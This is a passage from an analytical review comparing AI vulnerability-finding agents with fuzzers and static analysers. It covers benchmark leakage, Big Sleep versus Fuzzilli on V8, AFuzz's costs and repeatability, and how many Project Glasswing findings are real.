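These agents only read code, so this test doesn't measure how well agents that run code perform. The researchers counted a bug as found if the agent flagged any function that the official fix had changed, so an agent can score well by flagging many functions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent flagged 1,834 of the 3,347 functions it examined in FreeRDP. An agent that picked that many functions at random would be credited with finding more than half the bugs in FreeRDP, without producing a usable report. The new model raised fewer false alarms than the commercial ones, but the functions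 it flags are still only possible vulnerabilities.

None of the studies described here compares agents that run code with a typical CI rule set on the same known bugs, using the same definition of what counts as finding one. Hassler and colleagues tested rule checks but no agents. Hou and colleagues did test agents that run code, but they didn't include rule checks. Nie and colleagues tested both, but their agents did not run any code.

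Claude Code found 53% of the bugs in CyberGym, while CodeQL found a confirmed 7% of those in Magma. The gap is large enough to suggest that agents find more memory-safety bugs of the kind that crash a program. It doesn't show how many more, because Claude Code, unlike CodeQL, was told the right file and was tested only on bugs that a sanitizer can detect.

### Bugs the models may have seen in training

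Language models learn from public text, which can include bug reports, fixes and discussions of known vulnerabilities. An agent tested on an old bug might therefore rely on what its model learned about that bug in training instead of finding it. This problem, called data leakage, doesn't affect tests of fuzzers in the same way.

Wang and colleagues checked for leakage by comparing CyberGym bugs disclosed before and after each model's training data ended:

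| Model | Earlier bugs reproduced | Later bugs reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. But GPT-4.1's success rate fell by almost half, and each later group contained only 88 to 142 bugs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also took the low scores as a sign that models were not simply recalling answers, but that argument no longer works because scores are now above 80%. Nobody can repeat the comparison with a model trained on data from after April 2025, because CyberGym contains no newer bugs.

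Hou and colleagues tested the agents on ten memory-safety CVEs that became public after every model in the study was released, and turned off web search. Revelio again had the highest detection rate, which makes it less likely that leakage explains its lead. With only ten bugs, though, each bug found changes the rate by ten percentage points.

A model may also have learned how a program works without having seen the particular bug. Nie and colleagues noticed that two commercial models correctly flagged bugs in Nginx that depended on code the models had not been given, and suspected that the models had learned in training how Nginx handles requests. This would be an unfair advantage in a test meant to predict results on unfamiliar or private code, though it would help someone looking for bugs in Nginx itself.

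### Planted bugs and natural ones

The AIxCC organisers avoided most leakage by writing new bugs, usually modelled on old ones, but a planted bug may be easier to recognise than a natural one. In the final, a few planted bugs were back doors marked with the word "flag", as in a security puzzle, which a programmer could fix by deleting the code. In tasks that consisted of a code change, the changes with a planted bug were also shorter (163 to 1,407 lines) than those without one (3,200 to more than a million lines).

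Sets of natural bugs have a different bias, because they contain only bugs that somebody has found. Magma includes bugs regardless of how people found them, whereas every bug in CyberGym was originally found by a fuzzer. A set like CyberGym can't include the bugs that fuzzers are worst at finding, so it may understate what agents would add. It also leaves out nearly all logic bugs.

### Unequal budgets

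These studies gave fuzzers different resources. Hassler and colleagues gave each fuzzer ten runs of 48 hours, Zhang and colleagues used 16 cores per harness for up to six hours, and Nie and colleagues used one core per harness for 24 hours. The single core makes the poor result for fuzzers in Nie and colleagues' study less convincing, though Team Atlanta's experiment with Jazzer suggests that extra cores may not have helped much with the Java programs.

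The number of attempts matters for agents too. Wang and colleagues tested four agents that all used GPT-4.1, at about $2 per case. Each reproduced between 7% and 9.4% of the flaws, but together they reproduced 18.4%. Combining several agents or models can therefore raise the score considerably, even if none of the models is improved. MDASH combines them in this way, while Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% with one attempt per case. The five-point gap between their scores may reflect extra attempts as much as better searching.

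## Do agents and fuzzers find the same bugs in daily use?

Benchmarks test tools on known bugs, but in daily use the bugs are unknown and developers keep changing the code. Google runs an agent, Big Sleep, and a fuzzer, Fuzzilli, under these conditions on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Groß, a researcher at Project Zero, compared what the two reported from April to September 2026. They found similar numbers of vulnerabilities, but each found many that the other missed.

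### Two systems testing one engine

A JavaScript engine such as V8 runs the programs in web pages. An attacker can put any program on a page, so a memory-safety bug in V8 may let the attacker run code in a visitor's browser.

Many of the most serious bugs are in the engine's just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which speeds up programs by translating frequently used functions into machine code while the program is running. The compiler bases this code on how the function has been used so far. If a function that adds two values has only received integers, the compiler produces a fast version for integers and adds a check that the inputs are integers. If a later call passes another kind of value, the check fails and the engine goes back to the slow version.

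If the compiler wrongly leaves out a check, the fast code may treat one kind of data as another. Groß and colleagues describe a 2018 bug of this sort in WebKit, Apple's browser engine. The compiler merged several checks on the same value even though the value's type could change between them.

Ordinary fuzzers rarely trigger such bugs. To trigger one, a program has to run the same code many times in a consistent way, so that the engine compiles it, and then do something unexpected. Some older JavaScript fuzzers also wrapped every statement in error-handling code to keep their programs running. JIT compilers treat wrapped code differently, so these fuzzers missed many of the bugs.

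Fuzzilli builds its programs in a simplified language of its own and then translates them into JavaScript. A small example in Smith (2023), in *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, corresponds to this harmless program:

```js
function f(a) {
    const list = [a, a, a];
    return list.slice(1);
}
f(13.37);
```

Fuzzilli can change which value goes into the list, or insert instructions from another program and connect them to the values already there. The result is usually still a meaningful program. Fuzzilli found 17 confirmed vulnerabilities in the engines of Chrome, Firefox and Safari during its original six-month evaluation.

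Google now runs many copies of Fuzzilli continuously, and the first copies usually start testing a change to V8 within a few hours. Big Sleep, the agent that found the SQLite flaw in 2024, runs once a day. It reviews the new changes and writes a test for any bug it finds. Google says Big Sleep found bugs in V8 and in Chrome's graphics code in 2025. The comparison starts in April 2026 because the agent's automatic daily runs on V8 began then.

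Both systems send their results to ClusterFuzz, Google's software for sorting crashes, which files reports in Chrome's issue tracker. They therefore search the same new code, and the same developers handle their reports. None of the benchmark studies in the previous section compared an agent and a fuzzer under conditions this similar.

### Three counts, two winners

The system that comes out ahead depends on which reports Groß counts:

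| What is counted, April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep filed more reports than Fuzzilli, but only 22% of them carried the vulnerability label, compared with 56% of Fuzzilli's. In its early months, Big Sleep reported many problems with V8's configuration and with how V8's parts fit together, such as a mechanism meant to block unsafe settings that did not yet work properly. These were legitimate bugs, but they had little effect on users' security.

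Counting only the labelled reports puts Fuzzilli well ahead, but this count includes many duplicates. In one example from Groß, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report on 11 May and closed it later that day without any developer touching it. The report was most likely a duplicate of a bug developers already knew. ClusterFuzz compares crashes partly by their stack traces, which list the functions running at the time, and the two traces differed slightly. When developers fixed the known bug, the second test stopped failing.

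Nobody had marked this report as a duplicate, so removing marked duplicates would not have excluded it. Groß therefore counts a vulnerability as "actionable" only if developers made at least one code change that lists the report as fixed. The report must also not be marked as a duplicate or as describing intended behaviour.

About 21% of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities (37 of 178) and 47% of Big Sleep's (45 of 95) meet this standard. Duplicates probably explain most of the difference. Many copies of Fuzzilli run at once, and they can hit the same flaw through different programs, producing slightly different stack traces. Big Sleep runs once a day and writes each test for a specific bug it has already identified, so it has fewer chances to report the same flaw again.

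Duplicate reports describe real bugs, so neither percentage is a true positive rate. The discarded reports also may not waste much time, since ClusterFuzz closed the one in the example automatically.

Big Sleep found about 7.5 new vulnerabilities a month and Fuzzilli about 6.2, as shown in the last row of the table. Groß calls this roughly a tie. If each of the 82 finds had been equally likely to come from either system, a difference of eight or more between their totals would still occur over 40% of the time.

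### How much do the finds overlap?

Groß estimated the overlap at 25% by searching the issue tracker for bugs that both systems had reported. Groß also estimated an overlap of roughly 60% from separate experiments, which tested how many of the vulnerabilities reported since 2023 both systems could find in principle.

An overlap of 25% "in the specific bugs reported" most naturally means that a quarter of all the different bugs reported were found by both systems. If this applies to the actionable vulnerabilities, and each system's total includes the shared ones, then Fuzzilli's 37 and Big Sleep's 45 make about 66 different vulnerabilities: 16 found by both systems, 21 by Fuzzilli alone and 29 by Big Sleep alone. Other readings of the percentage give about 9 to 20 shared bugs. Under all of these readings, most of the vulnerabilities were found by only one system.

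Groß warns that the tracker method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that once one system reports a bug and developers fix it, the other may never find it. Fuzzilli might crash V8 a few hours after a change, and developers might fix the bug before Big Sleep's next daily run. Or Big Sleep might, on the first day, report a bug that Fuzzilli would have found after a month. In each case, the tracker would list only one system, even though both could have found the bug. Some shared bugs may also go unnoticed because the two systems' tests crash in different places, as happened with the duplicate from May.

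The experiments avoid the first problem, because an old bug doesn't disappear when one system finds it. But they may suffer from data leakage, since many V8 bugs from 2023 are already public. Unless the experiments controlled for this, Big Sleep would do better on Fuzzilli's old bugs than on new ones, and the 60% figure would be too high.

The two estimates also measure different things, so both could be right. The 25% describes what each system contributed while the other was running. The 60% is closer to what one system would find by itself, which is what a team needs to know before switching the other off. If Google stopped running Fuzzilli, Big Sleep would probably still find some of the 21 vulnerabilities in the example that now count as Fuzzilli's alone, but it would find them later.

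Even if agents and fuzzers can both find 60% of the vulnerabilities, each of the other 40% can be found by only one of the two. Groß therefore recommends that software makers use both, to find as many vulnerabilities as possible before they affect users. The fuzzers and static analysers in Hassler and colleagues' study overlapped even less in what they found.

### Bugs that suit one method

Fuzzilli is poorly suited to finding some kinds of bugs, such as the configuration bugs that Big Sleep reported. Fuzzilli writes JavaScript programs and runs them to see whether the engine fails. If a safety setting doesn't block what it should, a program may run without any failure, but an agent that reads the code can see what the setting was supposed to do.

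Variants of old bugs are another kind. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Willison quotes Project Zero as saying it started this work because attackers kept exploiting close variants of vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed, and fuzzing was not catching them.

Mozilla describes a Firefox bug that fuzzers had missed for years. The browser stored a number used to lay out HTML tables in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a value above 65,535. A limit in the code was supposed to keep the number small enough, but a special table setting bypassed it. To trigger the bug, a fuzzer would have had to combine that setting with an enormous table. Coverage feedback does little to steer it toward adding rows, because each new row mostly runs the same code as the one before.

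Mozilla also describes sandbox escapes as "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing". These bugs let an attacker out of the restricted process that handles web pages. In early 2026, Google's other Chrome agent, which reads source code without running it, found one that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. An attacker who had already taken over the restricted process could have used the bug to make the browser read files on the user's computer.

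Google still relies on fuzzers to find unlikely combinations of operations, and Fuzzilli is good at this. A JIT bug may require a particular sequence of ordinary operations, none of which looks wrong in the source code.

### Would other software give the same result?

V8 is an unusually hard test for an agent because its developers have fuzzed it heavily for years and Fuzzilli was designed for JavaScript engines. Most projects have only general-purpose fuzzers, which may do much worse against agents. In Team Atlanta's test, for example, Jazzer did much worse than a system that combined it with agents. Groß leaves comparisons on other programs, with other fuzzers and agents, to future work.

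The comparison also leaves out cost, so a project that can afford only one can't tell which would find more bugs for the same money. Google has put some effort into making ClusterFuzz more efficient but has not done the same for Big Sleep.

Google built both systems, so it has no obvious reason to favour one over the other, though it may have some reason to conclude that both are worth keeping. No outside group has repeated the comparison, but Groß published the tracker searches behind the raw counts, so other people can check those counts as Google makes the reports public. Park and Yun's agents have also found bugs in V8, which is some independent evidence that agents can add to the engine's fuzzing.

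Firefox's record looks much more one-sided. According to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 76 in March, which was itself a record. They came from these sources:

| Source | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Other runs of Claude Mythos Preview | about 37 |
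| Agents using other models, and older methods such as fuzzing | about 74 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla's own fuzzing therefore accounts for fewer than 74 of the 423, or less than 18%, while one AI model accounts for about 73%.

The agents' lead in Firefox is consistent with the near-tie on V8. Mozilla was using a new method on code that fuzzers had been testing for years. Fuzzers had already found many of the bugs they were good at finding, and the agents were searching for the rest. In V8, both systems were looking for bugs in new code, so neither had a backlog of bugs that the other had missed. Firefox as a whole also includes a lot of code that is harder to fuzz than a JavaScript engine. When The Decoder reported the figures, Mozilla was planning to have its agents check every new change automatically. A comparison with Firefox's fuzzers would then be closer to Groß's,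 and the agents' lead would probably shrink.

Published CVEs can't show whether agents and fuzzers find the same bugs in other projects. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to assign CVEs to vulnerabilities they find themselves. Mozilla used to group the memory-safety bugs it found internally under a single CVE and now publishes a separate advisory for each. Firefox's CVE total would have risen after that change even if its agents and fuzzers had found the same number of bugs as before.

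## How repeatable is an agent's search, and what does it cost?

An agent that searches the same code twice may report different bugs, and each search costs money. Park and Yun measured this variation and the cost on V8 with their system, AFuzz. They call their approach "agentic fuzzing", although AFuzz reasons about what to test instead of changing inputs at random.

### How AFuzz works

A fuzzer's seed is a sample input, but AFuzz's seed is a report of an old bug. This is a form of variant analysis, like Big Sleep's original task. Four agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, divide the work:

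1. The analyser reads the old report, the discussion and the fix, and explains what caused the bug.
2. The investigator searches V8's source for other places where the same cause could produce a bug, and writes a hypothesis about each.
3. The scenario analyser writes test programs for a hypothesis, runs them on V8 and revises them until one demonstrates the bug or it gives up.
4. The validator reruns each successful test and checks that it doesn't depend on, for example, a disabled security feature.

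Park and Yun then check each report themselves before sending it to the developers.

Similar old bugs tend to lead to similar hypotheses, so AFuzz records every hypothesis and its location in the code. If a new hypothesis concerns almost the same lines as an earlier one, a cheaper model checks whether the two are the same. AFuzz also picks old reports that differ as much as possible from those it has already used.

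One of the old bugs, which Big Sleep found in 2025, was in a V8 compiler that stored a count in a field too small for the largest possible values. Starting from the report of that bug, AFuzz found the same mistake in a different V8 compiler. Mutating the old test would have been very unlikely to expose the new bug, because the old test was written in JavaScript and triggering the new bug required WebAssembly, another language that browsers run.

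### Forty bugs in V8

Park and Yun ran AFuzz for about a month between February and April 2026. They collected 3,146 old reports but could afford to use only about 750. AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, including three that someone else had already reported. By the time Park and Yun wrote their paper, V8's developers had fixed 28 and confirmed two more. Google paid a total of $35,000 in rewards for four of the bugs, two of which received CVEs.

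Old V8 reports also helped AFuzz find bugs in other JavaScript engines. With 100 reports for each engine, it found five bugs in Firefox's SpiderMonkey, including one duplicate, and 14 in Safari's JavaScriptCore.

Park and Yun also ran the fuzzer Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours, and it found nothing. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because Google already runs many copies of Fuzzilli continuously and the short run reached only 18% of V8's code.

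### Cost per bug

To find out whether four agents were worth the expense, Park and Yun compared them with two simpler designs. One merged the investigator and scenario analyser, leaving three agents. The other gave the whole job to a single agent with much the same instructions. The results below are for the "high" effort setting, at which the model reasons most before acting:

| Test | Design | Old reports used | Bugs found | Model fees | Fees per bug |
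|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About $1,000 to spend | One agent | 82 | 8 | $994 | $124 |
| | Three agents | 62 | 3 | $994 | $331 |
| | Four agents | 39 | 3 | $986 | $329 |
| 100 old reports | One agent | 100 | 8 | $1,189 | $149 |
| | Three agents | 100 | 3 | $1,583 | $528 |
| | Four agents | 100 | 9 | $2,846 | $316 |

Park and Yun conclude that the single agent is better when money is scarce and the four agents are better when old reports are scarce. The single agent often divided the work on its own, starting helper agents and keeping a to-do list. In the 100-report test, it took an average of 51 minutes per report, and the four agents took two and a quarter hours.

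These counts are too small to show which design finds more bugs per dollar. If the one-agent and four-agent designs were equally productive per dollar, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The difference between nine bugs and eight is even weaker evidence. At the lowest effort setting, the order changed. With 100 reports, the four agents found four bugs for $766 and the single agent found none for $286.

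The fees also leave out the time people spent checking reports. Before the tests, Park and Yun spent another $1,068 on analysing 669 old reports so that AFuzz could choose dissimilar ones. Choosing dissimilar reports reduced repeated ideas but did not clearly lead to more bugs. In one test at medium effort, 100 randomly chosen reports led to six bugs, while 100 dissimilar ones led to three.

The old reports themselves seem to have mattered more. Park and Yun removed the analyser and told the other three agents to explore V8's main components without an old bug to start from. Across the three effort levels, this version found two bugs for about $3,100, or $1,550 each. With old reports, the four agents had found nine for about $2,980, or $330 each. AFuzz also rejected more of the agents' hypotheses as duplicates when they worked without the reports, 19–27% compared with 1–8%. A 9-to-2 split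 in bugs found would happen by chance about 7% of the time if the reports made no difference, so they probably helped.

Bugs in other software have cost much less to find. Revelio found 19 new bugs, at about $16 each, in projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave several models the same output allowance on each of 12 targets. Sol, the most productive model, had found 51 different bugs after using a third of its allowance, for about $1,500, or $29 each. Opus found 56 with its full allowance, at about $180 each. DeepSeek had the lowest cost per bug, $11, but found far fewer than Sol.

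These prices can't be used to rank the systems, because the targets and the definitions of a bug differ. The cost per bug also changes during a search, so the average is a poor estimate of what the next bug will cost. In the Windows study, Grok found 18 bugs with the first third of its allowance, six with the second and one with the last.

### Finding the same bug again

Park and Yun also tested how often AFuzz would find a bug again. They took 21 bugs that at least one design had found in the cost tests, and reran each design five times on the old report that had led to each bug. The four-agent design at high effort did best, finding the bug in 32 of 105 reruns (30%) and finding 15 of the 21 bugs (71%) at least once.

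If every bug had the same 30.5% chance of turning up in each run, more of them should have reappeared. The chance of missing a given bug in all five runs would be 0.695⁵, or about 16%, so about 84% of the bugs, or 17 to 18 of the 21, should have turned up at least once.

The shortfall is only two or three bugs, which could be chance. The results for individual bugs give better evidence that some are much easier to find than others:

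| Reruns that found the bug, out of 5 | Number of bugs | Number expected if all were equally easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 |

The agent found two of the 21 bugs in all five reruns. If all 21 had been equally easy to find, a result like this would occur in fewer than one in 500 such experiments. The three easiest bugs account for 14 of the 32 rediscoveries, so the average rediscovery rate of 30% is too low for them and too high for most of the others.

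Each bug had 45 reruns across three designs and three effort levels. The easiest bug turned up in 30 of them, and the seven hardest each turned up in only one, so every original find was repeated at least once.

These figures probably understate how hard it is to find an undiscovered bug. An agent had already found all 21 bugs, so the sample favours easy ones. Each rerun also started from an old report known to lead to the bug, whereas in an ordinary search nobody knows which report to use.

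Park and Yun acknowledge that they could not afford enough repetitions for statistical confidence, and they used only one model for these tests. They fixed the versions of the software around the model, but Anthropic could have changed the model without notice during the study. A newer model may also have a higher rediscovery rate or work better with a different design. The exact percentages may therefore change, but some bugs will probably still be harder to rediscover than others.

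### What a clean run means

A run that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the code is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that some code contains a certain bug, and an agent would find it in 30% of runs. After one clean run, the chance that the bug is there is still 41%. After five clean runs, it is 14%. If the agent would find the bug only once in 45 runs, five clean runs lower the chance to just 47%.

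Rerunning a rule-based analyser gives no extra information. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) compared Snyk's rule-based analyser with five configurations of Claude, running each five times on ten small JavaScript programs. The analyser gave identical results every time. Of the 158 Claude reports that matched one of the analyser's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Claude's other reports were much less consistent, with only 22 of 161 appearing in all five runs and 80 appearing in just one.

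Snyk used findings from the analyser it sells as the reference, so the 161 extra reports are not necessarily false. In one program, all 25 Claude runs reported a likely SQL injection that the analyser had missed and would miss on every rerun until someone changed its rules.

### Why do the runs differ?

An agent makes many choices during a search, such as which file to open and when to abandon an idea, and the model's randomness can change any of them. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that two runs match at every step. If each run makes *L* choices, and each choice has at most a probability *p* of being repeated, the limit is *pᴸ*. With 200 choices and a 99% chance of repeating each one, the limit is about 13%.

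Two different searches can still reach the same bug, so the reports may vary less between runs than the steps do. But the formula shows why lowering the model's randomness setting improves repeatability less than removing choices altogether, for example by having ordinary software decide which files to examine.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) tests BugStone-E2E, an agent system that has far fewer choices to make. The system uses rules derived from old security fixes to list suspicious places in a program, and a model judges each one. The paper reports ten scans of Pillow, a Python image library, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each scan asked the model about the same 8,115 places, in the same groups.

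The model flagged between 125 and 147 places in each of the ten scans. Together, the scans flagged 243 different places, but only 56 appeared in every scan and 55 appeared in just one. Three scans found 76% of the 243 on average, and five found 86%, so each further scan added less. Nobody tested these candidates, and those flagged in fewer scans may include many false alarms.

Repeated scans also can't find a bug in a place the system never checks. Developers later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, but 16 were outside the 8,115 places it checked. The ten scans together flagged four of the other five, and a typical scan flagged one.

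Studies of other kinds of bug found similar variation. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results over three repetitions. In *PROBE* (2026), which covers general programming bugs as well as security flaws, about 60% of one run's findings appeared in another run. The findings that recurred most often were more likely to match bugs that people had fixed.

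### Do different models find the same bugs?

If one model keeps missing a bug, another might find it. Echo, which sells a service combining several models, tested this on three open-source projects in 2026. Its announcement, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (IT Business Net, 2026), reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 produced 121 distinct findings after filtering. Only one finding came from all three models, 20 came from two, and each of the other 100 came from a single model. The runs cost $303 with Mythos, $30 with Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3.

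Two runs of the same model also report different vulnerabilities, so differences between models' findings aren't enough to show that the models have different blind spots. A study has to compare the overlap between models with the overlap between repeated runs of one model.

The Pillow study found that two GPT-5 mini scans differed about as much from each other as a GPT-5 mini scan did from one by the larger GPT-5.5. One GPT-5 mini scan flagged 79% of the places that another flagged, and 78% of those that GPT-5.5 flagged. After ten scans, GPT-5 mini had covered 97–99% of what the stronger models found. A GPT-5 mini scan cost about $161, compared with about $900 for GPT-5.5, so five scans with the small model cost less than one with the large model. Those five scans flagged about 208 different places, compared with 127 for the single GPT-5.5 scan. The models judged a fixed list of places,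 which gave them less opportunity to differ than if they had chosen where to look.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, gave the models more freedom. They tested 24 combinations of models and agent software, twice each, on a program that routes requests to language models. The agents investigated about 150 files selected by simple pattern matching. After review, the researchers counted 265 separate security flaws whose details had not been public before the test.

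In its two runs, the best combination found 60% of the 265 flaws that all the agents found together. Its true detection rate could be lower, because every agent may have missed some flaws. About 14% of the flaws were found by only one model. That is far below Echo's 83%, but there were many more models and runs here, so each flaw had more chances to be found twice. The overlap between a single model's two runs also varied widely, with 35% to 83% of the distinct findings appearing in both runs, depending on the model.

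*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) compared repeating one model with mixing several. The test used 95 known CVEs that AISLE, the researchers' employer, had found with its own agents. Ten small models each read the relevant files four times. On average, one pass found 68% of what the same model found in all four.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 CVEs (68%) in four passes. One pass by each of four leading models found 68 CVEs on average, so mixing models improved detection only slightly. Mixing cheap models roughly halved the cost, however. Twelve passes divided among three of them found 70 CVEs for $66, while Luna's four passes cost $128. The models received the right files and only had to describe each flaw, so these low costs don't apply to an agent that must search a whole project and produce a working test.

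Models can also seem to disagree more than they do because they count bugs differently. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Models Differ in the Vulnerabilities They Find!* describes one run by each of three models on the same code. The models reported 15, 13 and 13 problems, and their findings did not fully match. The model that reported 15 had split similar problems into separate findings, so its higher total did not mean it had found more.

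*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found much less benefit from mixing models in general code review. Its five models largely detected the same bugs in 150 code samples, and adding a second model to Claude Haiku 4.5 mainly added false alarms. The models may have agreed more because reviewing a short change leaves less room for different searches than exploring a large program does. A second model may not be worth adding, since people have to check its false alarms as well as the new bugs it finds.

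## How many of the reported vulnerabilities are real?

Most reports that people have checked describe real bugs, but developers may accept far fewer of them as vulnerabilities. The largest public record comes from Anthropic, which launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. About 50 partner organisations search their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, while Anthropic searches open-source projects and publishes running totals for that work on a dashboard.

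### From candidate to fix

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 680 projects that had received reports and for others that had not yet heard from it:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
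| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced. Six security firms try to reproduce the candidates they receive, decide whether each bug is real and how severe it is, and write reports for the maintainers. They confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. Anthropic did not publish an equivalent true positive rate for the 500 flaws in its February 2026 study.

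The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic did not choose that sixth at random. It prioritizes findings of critical and high severity, and before the review the only severity rating is Claude's own. The 94.2% is therefore weak evidence of how many of the other 31,590 candidates are real. The true positive rate for the whole set could range from 16%, if none of them are real, to 99%, if all of them are. It is presumably somewhere in between, but the dashboard doesn't have the data to narrow that range.

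The dashboard's definition of "real" is also broad. It includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because normal use of the program never reaches the faulty code. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a smaller test in which penetration testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of a new Anthropic scanner. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The true positive rate was 99% if duplicates count as real, as they do on the dashboard, and 88% if they don't.

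Claude's severity ratings are less reliable than its claims that a bug exists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, by May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and confirmed as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Part of this gap comes from selection, because if reviewers start with the findings Claude rates highest, their sample will include more that it overrated.

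### VulnCheck's criticism

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a security company that sells data to help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. The company has criticised Project Glasswing several times, most recently in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic in seven months, about 0.5% of all the CVEs published that year, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

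VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. Of these, 217 were labeled "fixed", about 1,670 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Since September, the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000 and the number of fixes in the ledger by 15. VulnCheck called these numbers damning.

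The figure of 15 fixes is misleading, because the ledger lags behind the dashboard. In September, Garrity noted that the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger only 202. By November, the dashboard's total had risen by 208, to 629, while the ledger's had risen by 15. VulnCheck's count of 442 CVEs also suggests that the ledger is missing many fixes, since maintainers usually publish a CVE along with the fix. It is still fair to criticize Anthropic's record-keeping, because outsiders can't use the ledger to check the dashboard's total.

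Anthropic labels a finding in the ledger as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If the bug was already known elsewhere, Anthropic withdraws the entry instead. The duplicates therefore show mainly that Claude found the same bugs more than once. VulnCheck interprets them as a sign that other people found and fixed the bugs while Anthropic's reports waited. Duplicates make up 23% of the ledger, and if the remaining candidates include a similar share, the total of 37,966 overstates the number of different bugs by thousands.

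Delay does cause some wasted work, however. In September, Garrity found 18 bugs in the ledger that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

VulnCheck also asks how the true positive rate could rise from 90.8% in May to 94.2% while the number of duplicates increased. Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real bug as a true positive, so these duplicates don't lower the rate.

Attackers exploited two of the flaws, including a database injection in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. This count reflects attackers' behaviour and does not show how many reports are correct. It excludes real vulnerabilities that developers fix before attackers learn of them, and the programme's purpose is to prevent attacks. Still, the low number gives some reason to doubt that most of these flaws were about to be exploited.

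CVE totals can also hide a large number of fixes. Mozilla, for example, grouped 316 internally found bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVEs.

### Reports that nobody has reviewed

Anthropic blames the slow progress on a shortage of people to check the findings. In October 2026, it had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000. It wrote that month in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity". By 2 November, it had nearly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed fewer than 400 more.

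OSS Scanner, a free service announced in the October post, sends Claude's reports to maintainers without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as an optional fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs an attacker might control and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports. Anthropic normally discloses a vulnerability after 90 days but sets no such deadline for these unreviewed reports. Anthropic warns that the reports may overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions.

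VulnCheck objects that the service moves the work of validation onto maintainers. It does, but only for maintainers who ask for the service, and some of them are pleased with the results. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people", particularly when they came with a working exploit that an engineer could check right away.

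#### curl

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published detailed results from two Claude scans. The first, in May 2026, used Mythos to read about 178,000 lines of source code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) and the curl security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false positives because curl's documentation already described the behaviour.

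The second scan came from OSS Scanner. On 5 November, curl received 45 reports of vulnerabilities, with reproducers and often a proposed fix, plus 23 reports of ordinary bugs that the team has not yet analysed. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
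| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. (VulnCheck had given less complete figures on 9 November, when curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities and was still assessing nine.)

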